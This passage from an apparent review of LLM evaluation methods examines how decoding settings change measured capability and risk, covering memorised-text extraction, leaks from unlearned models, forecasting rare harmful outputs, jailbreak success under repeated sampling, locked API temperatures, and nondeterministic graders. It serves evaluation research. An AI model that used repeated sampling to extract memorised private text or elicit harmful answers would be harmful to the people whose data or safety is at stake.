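The opening word, "Alright", is an intermediate case. It came from the trained model, but one fixed word can't contain the solutions to 120 different problems, so the knowledge behind that third of the gain must have been in the base weights. The later replacements depend on the problem and amount to about 250 tokens in an average answer, which is enough for the trained model to supply parts of the solution itself.

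## Measuring low-probability behaviour that greedy decoding misses

Even 256 samples will almost always miss an answer that a model gives once in a million tries. An evaluator who knows which answer to look for can compute its probability directly. The evaluator runs the model once on the question followed by the answer, which gives the probability of each answer token given the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer.

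In practice, evaluators add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which prevents software from rounding the tiny probability of a long answer to zero. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11. These add up to −1.02, and exp(−1.02) is 0.36, the same as the product.

The score still depends on the decoding settings. To score an answer at T = 0.5 or with nucleus sampling, the evaluator must rescale the probabilities at each step, which requires the probabilities of the other tokens too.

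### Reading a probability or asking a question

One such test compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". An evaluator can also quote the start of the sentence and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models: three sizes of Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible ending (an archer releases an "arrow" or an "interview") and prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied".

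Direct probabilities generally did as well as or better than the prompted answers. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar.

Hu and Levy read probabilities in both conditions and never sampled an answer, so the decoder did not cause this disagreement. To answer a question, the model must apply the rule and report the result. If it ranks the wrong one-token answer first, no temperature can reverse the order. Direct scoring can therefore detect knowledge that changing the sampling settings would not bring out. It is less informative for someone who wants to ask the model about grammar, since a model could write grammatical sentences and still give poor advice on other people's sentences.

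### Memorised text

Developers often report how much of its training text a model can reproduce. The usual test gives the model the start of a passage, for instance 50 tokens, and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss a memorised passage. Under greedy decoding, Pythia-12B, an open model, matched the first 36 tokens of one continuation but missed the 37th, which it ranked second. With top-k sampling (k = 40, T = 1), the model reproduces all 50 tokens with probability 16.2%.

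Let q be the probability that one sample reproduces the passage. The chance p of at least one reproduction in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for pass@k. Solving for n gives the number of samples needed to reach a chosen p:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

| Probability per sample (q) | Samples for p = 50% | Samples for p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 14 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
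| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

Scoring the passage gives q directly, so there is no need to draw these samples. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by drawing 1,000 continuations of each from Pythia-6.9B, and the predicted and observed chances matched. They also found that greedy decoding underestimates how much text a user could extract, even for modest values of n and p. The gap was wider for larger models and for passages that occurred more often in the training data.

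Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. Suppose the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding reproduces the full text every time, but a single sample at T = 1 does so only 8% of the time. Hayes and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Carlini and colleagues that random sampling is a bad way to extract memorised text because its purpose is to produce novel text. That objection is reasonable if someone samples only once, but it is weak if they can sample 30 times, since they would then get the full text at least once about 91% of the time.

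A model is very unlikely to reproduce a passage this long by luck. Even a q of 0.1% requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A model that had never seen the passage and gave each correct token a probability of 30% would reproduce all 50 tokens about once in 10²⁶ tries. The evaluator still has to decide how high q must be to matter, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets a minimum.

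### Deleted knowledge that comes back

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text, without harming its other knowledge. Evaluators have mostly tested it by asking the model about the removed material and reading the greedy answer. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead sampled answers, generally 1,024 per question with top-p at 0.9.

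One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone. Scholten and colleagues counted how often sampled answers contained the keyword for each question, then calculated an upper limit on the true rate with 99% confidence. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 answers, the limit passes 10% only if about 80 of them contain the keyword, so these high limits are not merely the result of a small sample.

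The results were less one-sided on TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. For two unlearning methods, the average score of the sampled answers matched the greedy score, but individual answers varied considerably. Greedy decoding therefore reflected these models' typical answers but was a poor guide to the most revealing answer in a large batch.

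Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing answer directly with leak@k, the expected highest score among k sampled answers. A higher score means that more of the removed information has come back. If the scores are only 0 or 1, leak@k is pass@k with a leak counted as a success. On three benchmarks, leak@k rose sharply with k for almost all existing unlearning methods. However, the methods ranked mostly the same as under greedy decoding, so greedy tests could still show which method worked best.

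Reisizadeh and colleagues trace the leaks to the first sensitive token. Greedy decoding never picks it, but once sampling does, the model becomes much more confident about the tokens that follow. Sampling produced Cage's birth year and the Pythia passage in the same way.

One of their examples also shows why a leak is not always proof of memory. The question is which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy answers but produced 669 at least once in 64 samples at T = 0.2. So did a model retrained without the relevant news articles. The answer is easy to guess because it is close to 666. If a model with no knowledge of the story guessed 669 just 5% of the time, it would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 64 samples. Unlearned models should therefore be compared with the retrained model, and unlearning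 has failed to the extent that they give the removed answer more often than it does.

The two groups also propose different remedies. Scholten and colleagues add a training penalty that makes the model nearly certain of its replacement answers to questions about the removed material. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model's average confidence is above 0.9, but anyone who has the weights can switch this rule off. The penalty changes the weights themselves, but if its main effect is to spread the logits further apart, a higher temperature could bring the old answer back, because sampling divides the logits by the temperature.

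Reisizadeh and colleagues object that good unlearning should suppress only the sensitive answers and leave the rest varied. Their method repeatedly samples from the model during training, finds the answers that leak most and trains against them. On TOFU, this brought leak@k to almost zero for up to 128 samples. For any single question, 128 samples without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 2.3%.

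### Forecasting what a test is too small to show

A company may test a few thousand prompts before a release and then receive millions of queries a day. Even if it knew the exact probability of a dangerous response to every tested prompt, the most dangerous prompt would probably be one that nobody had tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this problem by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a small sample. The method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. It forecasts from the extreme quantiles of these probabilities, the levels that only a small share of prompts exceed.

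Suppose, as a simplified example, that 10% of tested prompts have an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, 1% are above 1 in 10 million, and 0.1% are above 1 in a million. Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the probability becomes ten times higher. If the pattern continues, one prompt in a million has a probability above 1 in 1,000. None of the tested prompts came near that level. Someone who tried such a prompt 1,000 times would have at least a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour.

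Small errors in the pattern grow as the forecast extends further. If the probability rises only fivefold at each step beyond the tested range, the one-in-a-million prompt has a probability of 1 in 8,000, an eighth of the forecast. The extrapolation also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so a test on ordinary users' questions is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a determined attacker.

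An earlier method by Wu and Hilton (2024) forecasts how often a model will greedily produce one particular token across an artificial set of prompts, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. The newer method covers broader kinds of behaviour and also lets the sampled answer vary. A model that is safe under greedy decoding on every tested prompt may therefore still fail in use, either because sampling produces an unlikely answer or because the prompt is unusual.

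### *Stochastic CHAOS*

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against greedy testing in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that greedy decoding hides both emergent abilities (those that appear suddenly as models grow) and rare dangerous answers. They compare one greedy answer with several samples, usually drawn at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9. The table gives examples from four of their five experiments.

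| Test and model | One greedy answer | Several samples | How the samples count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept when questions are reworded, GPT-4o | 75–84% | 87–93% | Majority vote of 10 |
| Summaries that meet every instruction, Mixtral-8×22B | 49% | 68% | Best of 8 |
| Reasoning problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | Any of 16 correct |
| Harmful requests that succeed, Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | Any of 8 harmful |

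In the fifth experiment, open models had to classify the sentiment of short texts and detect sarcasm from a few examples in the prompt. A majority vote of 16 samples beat the greedy answer by 8 to 22 points for most models.

These results may not all be measurements. The reasoning table's caption includes the phrase "simulated values", the safety table's caption includes "In our simulations", and a plot of accuracy against the number of samples is labelled "Placeholder". Some of the numbers also conflict. According to the text, the gain on the summary task levels off at 10 to 13 points for the best models, but the table shows gains of 16 points for LLaMA-3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B.

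Even if every number is real, the comparisons mix the effect of randomness with the effect of extra attempts. Sixteen tries with credit for any success will normally beat one try. One of the three reasoning tests consists of yes-or-no questions, on which 16 coin flips would include the right answer 99.998% of the time. In the summary task, the procedure picks the best of eight candidates by the same scores later used to grade it, which gives it an unfair advantage. Joshi and colleagues describe a single-sample condition for this task, which would have separated the two effects, but omit it from their table of results. Song and colleagues made that comparison on other tests and found that greedy decoding usually beat the average sample.

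The majority votes are fairer, because voting requires no knowledge of the answer. They show at most that a model does better with voting than with one greedy answer. To show that greedy decoding makes emergent abilities vanish, Joshi and colleagues would need an ability that jumps at a certain model size under sampling and stays absent under greedy decoding. Their greedy scores on sentiment and sarcasm are lower than the majority-vote scores, but the ability is present in both. LLaMA-3 70B, one of their largest models, gained only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm from voting.

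They also claim that greedy decoding hides more of the risk in stronger models. In their safety table, the gap between greedy and sampled success rates is 25 to 27 points for five of the seven models, both weak and strong. The hidden share rises from 45% to 89% across those five because the risk visible under greedy decoding falls. The total risk also falls, from 55% of harmful requests to 28%, so the hidden share alone could make the safest model in the table look like the most dangerous.

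If a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, at least one of 16 samples will be harmful 15% of the time, even if the greedy answer is safe. Greedy tests can also overstate the danger, as they can with memorised text. But Scholten and colleagues found that sampled answers to 100 harmful requests revealed more toxicity than greedy ones in three small models, so greedy testing underestimated the danger at least in those models.

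### When a probability is hard to read or to use

Scoring a known answer requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's work. Without these probabilities, an evaluator has to sample, and rarer behaviours take more samples to find.

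A second difficulty is that one answer can take many forms. If the answer is "1964", the model might also write "In 1964" or "Cage was born in 1964", and scoring only the first form understates the chance that it gives the year. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that leads to it. Hayes and colleagues extend their definition to near copies of a passage, but the number of near copies grows very quickly as more tokens are allowed to differ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 2.5 million variants that differ in one token and three trillion that differ in two.

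Harmful behaviour often has no particular text to score, so evaluators sample answers and have a classifier judge them. The classifier's mistakes matter more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. About 99% of the flagged answers will be harmless, and an evaluator who counts them without reading them will overestimate the rate of harmful answers about a hundredfold.

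The same tiny probability can matter little for a useful capability and a lot for a harmful behaviour. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries can't solve it for most purposes, because few users could ever find the right answer among the wrong ones. But an insult to a distressed user does harm without anyone having to look for it, and a service that produces one in every million conversations will do so about ten times a day if it holds ten million conversations daily.

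With other hazards, as with skills, the person who wants the output has to be able to recognise it. A thief can test a leaked card number, as Hayes and colleagues point out, so even a rare leak is valuable to someone with enough attempts. Someone who wants dangerous technical instructions but can't tell correct ones from wrong ones gains much less from one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

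## What evaluators can control in deployed models

When evaluators use a commercial model through its API, the company runs the decoder. For years, companies let customers set the temperature and truncation with each request, but several have now restricted these settings, mainly on models that reason before they answer. Outside evaluators of the restricted models can't repeat most of the temperature experiments run on open models.

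### What the companies accept

Anthropic restricted the sampling settings in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, let customers set temperature or top-p, but not both in one request. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, 2026 with changes that broke existing programs. Anthropic's advice on switching models describes one of these changes: any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k now returns an error. The same restriction applied to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. In August, Anthropic removed the three settings from its Python library. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells customers of its newest models, released in November, to leave all three out.

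Google still accepts a temperature setting for its Gemini 3 models, but its *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, customers can set temperature and top-p or request token probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". At any other effort level, requests that include these parameters produce an error.

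| Model | Temperature and truncation | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 weights (April 2025) | Any value | On or off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Temperature or top-p, not both | A budget of tokens |
| Gemini 3 series (from November 2025) | Google recommends T = 1.0 | Up to four thinking levels |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Only at effort "none" | Effort levels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and later | Default values only | Effort levels |

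People who download a model's weights can use any decoder they like, so developers of open-weight models can only recommend settings. Alibaba recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 for Qwen3 when it reasons, and warns that greedy decoding can cause endless repetition. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its reasoning model R1.

A company that publishes a model's weights may still restrict the sampling settings on its own service. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a test of models on financial texts, omitted the temperature setting for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, because the service rejected requests at T = 0. Someone running the same weights on their own computers could have used greedy decoding.

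### The reasons they give and the settings they offer instead

Google says that it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature, and that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematics. Pipis and colleagues found similar looping in open reasoning models, but the warning may not apply to every task, since *Artificial Phantasia* found no such effect for Gemini 3 Pro on mental imagery.

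Anthropic gives no such technical reason. It recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, and tells customers who used T = 0 to get repeatable answers that this "never guaranteed identical outputs". That is true, but T = 0 did remove much of the variation between runs. A prompt can't replace it, because the decoder still draws each token at random even when the customer asks for a cautious answer.

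The main setting that Anthropic and Google both now offer controls how much the model reasons. Anthropic calls it effort and provides five levels, from low to max, on its newest models. Google calls it the thinking level and describes the levels as relative allowances rather than exact numbers of tokens. Even the lowest, "minimal", does not guarantee that the model skips reasoning.

Like temperature, effort can change a score, but it is harder to hold constant. A temperature of 0.7 divides the logits by 0.7 in every model, whereas "high" effort can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, but its default is medium instead of high. An evaluator who doesn't set the effort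 level would therefore compare Opus 5.5 at medium effort with Opus 5 at high effort.

Anthropic warns that the max effort level can lead Opus 5 to overthink simple tasks. Reasoning counts towards the limit on a response's length, so with a low limit Fable 5.2 can run out of tokens before it writes any answer. If an evaluator marks the empty response as wrong, the score will reflect the limit as well as the model's capability.

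Anthropic also controls where the decoder's random numbers come from. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that new Claude models choose between suitable words using a secret key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can then estimate how likely Claude is to have written a text. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act and has found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

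Those tests don't settle whether the watermark makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike than independent draws. This could happen if the same preceding words always favour the same choice, and extra tries would then improve pass@k less than the formula predicts. Anthropic also warns that on older models that still accept sampling settings, text generated with non-default values may not reliably carry the watermark. It does not cite this as a reason for locking the settings, which happened four months before it announced the watermark.

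### Settings that have no effect

An evaluator who gets an error knows that a setting is unavailable, but those who reach models through an intermediary may not get one. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k that a customer sends for Opus 4.7. An evaluator could request five temperatures, receive five sets of answers all sampled at the same temperature, and conclude that temperature makes no difference.

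*PhysAI-Bench* recorded nearly constant accuracy for Claude Fable 5 at four temperatures, but the settings may never have reached the decoder, because Anthropic had begun rejecting non-default values before it released the model. Evaluators can check this by asking the model for a random number between 1 and 1,000 a hundred times at T = 0. If the decoder applies the setting, the model should return very few different numbers.

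Published descriptions of which sampling settings an API accepts can be wrong. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models that grade the work of AI agents, ran three open models at T = 0.15 and three commercial models at their providers' default settings, on the grounds that the commercial APIs did not support T = 0. But one of the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does accept a temperature setting. Its API rejects requests that set both temperature and top-p, which might explain the mistake.

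*AgentJudgeBench* compared scores at T = 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 to check whether the difference in temperature mattered, and found that they varied by at most 0.6 percentage points. This suggests that temperature has little effect on the average score, but the comparison did not include T = 0.15, which the open models used.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Even with greedy decoding, which is deterministic in theory, the same prompt can produce different answers because the logits can change slightly from one run to the next. These changes occur because computers round numbers, and the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions.

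Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Computing a logit involves many sums, often with thousands of terms each. The chips that run language models split these sums into parts and then combine the results. How they split them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

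Most of these differences are harmless because the top token is well ahead. If a model gives "pass" a probability of 0.95 and "fail" 0.05, their logits are 2.9 apart, far more than rounding would normally change them. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the gap is only 0.004, so a small rounding difference can reverse the order and make greedy decoding pick the other token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's answers vary at temperature 0. They gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as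 "New York City".

Horace He and colleagues showed that the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size. Many engineers had blamed it on chips finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but the calculations usually give identical results when the batch is the same. After the team rewrote the relevant programs to do each sum in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

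The fix that makes a model's answers repeatable also makes the model slower. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. Improving one part of the fix reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the usual software. Only whoever runs the server can apply the fix. It doesn't make answers more accurate, since the model will give the same answer every time even if another was almost equally probable.

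Test scores can vary between runs even when the settings are meant to make the output deterministic. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2025), Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks under such settings, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. They also compared the best and worst scores possible if each question's answer could be picked from any run, and these differed by up to 70%. Both figures are the largest observed, so they don't describe a typical task.

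Greedy success rates of exactly 0 or 1 are therefore an idealisation. On a real server, a question whose answer depends on a near-tie between the most likely tokens can have a success rate anywhere between 0 and 1, even at T = 0.

Refusals can vary in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused in some runs but not others for 5.1% of prompts at T = 0 and 23.6% at T = 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each response as a refusal or not, so some of the variation may have come from its classifications.

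*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) shows how much more an evaluator can control with open weights. It generated answers of at most eight tokens with temperature 0, top-p 1 and seed 1234, and also scored the answer options directly by their probabilities. It describes both methods as deterministic given the weights. This is mathematically correct, but rounding could still change the result if two options are almost tied. Small differences have little opportunity to grow in such short answers.

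### When the grader changes its mind

Many evaluations use a second language model to grade the answers of the first. The grader has its own decoding settings, which evaluators can easily overlook. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the grader ran at the provider's default temperature of 1.0. Borderline answers then received different verdicts in identical runs, with disagreement on a single item reaching about 50% over 20 runs.

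Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two companies under several sampling settings. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the changes in verdicts but did not eliminate them. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed with top-k set to 1, which leaves the decoder only one token to pick. A random draw can't change the verdict under that setting, so either the logits changed or the company changed something else in its system.

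The seven items were borderline cases, so the result doesn't mean that one or two in every seven verdicts are unreliable. But 20 runs can miss less frequent changes. If an item gets a different verdict in 5% of runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that all 20 runs will agree.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern in two of OpenAI's smaller models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's verdict flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips came from 7 of 29 questions, one of which had a flip rate of 50%. If 7.9% is the average over all 29 questions, the average for those seven was about 33%.

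Near-ties would produce this concentration. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested models as judges of safety, also found changes at T = 0 and attributed them to judges that gave almost equal logits to the two answers they were comparing. It notes that such a change may be reasonable, since the two answers may be about equally safe. But a record of only one verdict doesn't show how close the decision was, which matters if a company uses the verdict to decide whether to release a model.

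Some graders now have locked settings, which makes the oversight in aisev unavoidable. Tamba notes that an evaluator who uses Opus 4.7 or 4.8 as a grader can't lower its temperature. The financial study that had trouble with Kimi graded sixteen models with Opus 4.6 at T = 0 and four others with Opus 4.8, using the same prompt and rules. Opus 4.8 doesn't accept T = 0, so it presumably graded those four at its default temperature.

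Independent judges regraded 100 of the study's items and agreed with the original grades on 89% to 94% of them, so a large error in the rankings is unlikely. This check does not measure how often Opus 4.8 would give a different grade if it graded the same item again, which could matter for two models whose scores are a few points apart.

### Who can still vary the decoder

Outside evaluators of a model with locked sampling settings can draw many answers, calculate pass@k at the default setting, and change the prompt and the effort level. They can't compare greedy decoding with sampling or look for the temperature that works best for a given number of tries. For anyone outside Anthropic, a score for Opus 5 describes the model together with Anthropic's decoder, and Harding and Sharadin's fixed point rule would favor treating the temperature as part of the model.

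Customers could once write the first words of Claude's reply, much as Wang and Zhou did with PaLM-2, but Anthropic's recent models reject such requests. Instructing the model to start with those words is not equivalent, because the instruction changes the text the model responds to.

Evaluators may also be unable to read a model's full reasoning. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the API would never return the model's raw chain of thought, only summaries on request. Wen and colleagues used the full text of the reasoning to separate valid solutions from lucky answers, which an evaluator can't do reliably with only a summary.

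How much of a model's capability a fixed temperature hides depends on the question and on the model. A default of 1.0 would have been close to the best in most of Orly and colleagues' tests with 1,024 tries, but often too high for a single try. At that temperature, some of the older models that Song and colleagues tested lost much of their programming score. Newer reasoning models may lose far less, particularly if their developers trained them at the default temperature, but if a company has locked a model's settings, only the company can test this.

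A system with a locked temperature is the right one to test for what customers and attackers with only API access can do, because neither can change the setting. The company can run the weights with any decoder, and so could anyone who stole them. If an outside evaluator finds no sign of a dangerous ability at the default setting, the result is direct evidence about the public service but weaker evidence about what the weights could do with other decoders.

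## Should evaluators fix, optimise or report over sampling settings?

Evaluators who control the decoder can run every model at the same setting, search for each model's best setting, use each developer's recommended setting, or test several settings and report all the results. The choice can change which of two models scores higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, Song and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred a model's answer to a baseline's. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7% and Llama-3-8B 23.5%, but with sampling at T = 1, Llama led by 18.4% to 16.1%.

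### The same setting for every model

Fixing one setting takes the least work, because the evaluator doesn't have to search for good settings. The evaluator can also add next year's models to the same table, and can't favour one model by trying more settings for it. HELM, a large evaluation project from Stanford University, applied this policy to prompts. According to Harding and Sharadin, it varied some background conditions between models and tasks but gave every model the same prompts. Liang and colleagues, who created HELM, accepted that other prompts would give better results and might change the ranking. They regarded the prompt as part of the user's behaviour and hoped that future models would all work well with the same prompts.

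Harding and Sharadin object that identical conditions can hold one model back more than another. The differences in architecture, training data and tuning that lead people to compare models probably also affect the conditions each model needs to show what it can do. Greedy decoding, for example, suits many models on school mathematics but makes some reasoning models loop. A shared temperature also doesn't have the same effect on every model. If one model's logits are twice as far apart as another's, it needs twice the temperature to produce the same probabilities.

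An evaluator can answer this objection by limiting the claim to the setting tested. "Model A beats model B at T = 0" is true whatever happens at other temperatures, and it is useful to a company whose software always runs at T = 0. The objection applies when someone drops the condition and reports that A is better at mathematics. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. If people all use the models at one common setting, scores at that setting may be a good guide to the results they will get.

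### Each model at its best

To compare abilities fairly, Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the background conditions in which it succeeds most. They include only conditions that matter where the evaluator expects people to use the model, and they think the best conditions will often be the same across current models.

A search for the best conditions could find conditions that do the task for the model, such as a prompt that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin reply that only conditions under which the model is trying to do the task should count, which rules out such prompts. Evaluators can rule out decoders that check answers themselves, like the one that let UNIFORM add, by listing the permitted settings before they start.

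Evaluators who optimise sampling settings also have to say what "best" means. A temperature that gives the highest pass@1 may be a poor choice for pass@100, so each measure needs its own search. No search covers every setting, and Harding and Sharadin suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning could replace a long search. If a model learns a task with very little computation compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that no tested temperature does, but the result is harder to interpret because, on their account, the fine-tuned model is a different model.

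Official guidance supports tuning when the aim is to find out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It says that evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but that how far they standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. It warns that too little effort at elicitation understates a model's abilities, and that overfitting to the test questions makes the score misleading. The guidance draws on the UK AI Security Institute's approach to elicitation and, for tests of agents, cites an example protocol from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

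### The cost of tuning on the test questions

Suppose an evaluator runs a model through a 30-problem exam once at each of 13 temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, and reports the best score. Suppose also that temperature makes no difference, and that the model solves each problem half the time at every setting. The standard error, which measures how far a single score typically falls from the true value, is

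√(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091,

or about 9 points. The highest of 13 independent scores will on average be 1.67 standard errors above the true value, which is 15 points. The evaluator would therefore report about 65% for a model whose true score is 50% at every temperature.

Problems that the model solves half the time produce the most noise. If its success rates across problems range evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error is 7.5 points and the best score is about 12 points too high. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the others, there is no noise and no inflation. Running the exam ten times at each temperature and averaging the scores reduces the 15-point inflation to about 5 points. The inflation is also smaller if scores at different temperatures tend to rise and fall together, which could happen if the runs share random seeds.

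The bias does the most harm when an evaluator tunes only one of the models being compared. On these assumptions, a developer who tries 13 settings for a new model and one for an old model will find that the new model leads by 15 points on average, even if the two are equally good. Equal tuning removes this advantage when both models' scores are equally noisy, although both scores will still be too high. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore gave every sampler the same number of trials in the min-p dispute. Researchers sometimes choose to tune a rival method on the test questions, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested AutoDeco, because the bias then favours the rival.

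The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of problems and report the score on another. A temperature that won by luck on the tuning problems has no such luck on the new ones, so in the example its average score there is 50%. The International Network calls the failure to separate the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three groups with no problems in common:

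- two to five problems for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% of the problems for tuning
- 20% to 30% for the final score

The percentages are only a starting point, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

A 30-problem exam is too small to divide in this way. The final group would contain six to nine problems, and one run through nine problems that the model solves half the time has a standard error of 17 percentage points. Tuning on similar problems from elsewhere would be better, for instance by choosing a temperature on the 2024 AIME and reporting the score on the 2025 AIME. This can go wrong if the older exam was in the model's training data, because the best temperature for recalling a memorised answer may not be the best for solving a new problem.

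Cross-validation is another option. The evaluator divides the 30 problems into five groups of six, chooses a temperature using four groups, scores the model on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for scoring. No problem then influences the temperature used to score it. But the five rounds may select different temperatures, in which case the average score describes the tuning procedure rather than any one setting.

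### How far seeds and settings move reasoning scores

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much reasoning scores vary when only the random seed changes. They ran nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on the 2024 AIME, the 40-problem AMC23 and MATH-500, keeping the temperature at 0.8 and top-p at 0.9.

They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation much above 9. In their final results, which average ten runs, the largest standard deviation on the 2024 AIME is 8.9. One run is still a poor guide to a model's ability, because even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model will differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time.

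Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Some of this is due to chance. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 5 points and temperature has no effect, the highest and lowest of eleven ten-run averages will typically be about 5 points apart. Most of the 15-point difference is therefore probably real. The 8-point difference is less certain because it is the largest among 27 model-test combinations. Higher temperatures generally raised peak accuracy but made scores less stable, while higher top-p improved accuracy without reducing stability.

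Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. They also recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping the same values for all tasks. If the evaluator chooses those values by their results on all the tasks, this reduces tuning bias, because a lucky score on one 30-problem exam counts for less. Careful tuning doesn't remove all variation, since the same model's average AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

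They then retested published models with tuned settings and the same software. Three of these, the Open-RS models, were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, and their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. On the 2024 AIME, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original model. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same original, scored 37.0%, and it also led by 8 points on the 2025 exam. Sampling settings are unlikely to explain why the Open-RS gains disappeared, because the developers had used the same temperature and top-p as DeepSeek. The number of runs and differences in software are more likely causes.

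### Why a lower temperature does not make a score more precise

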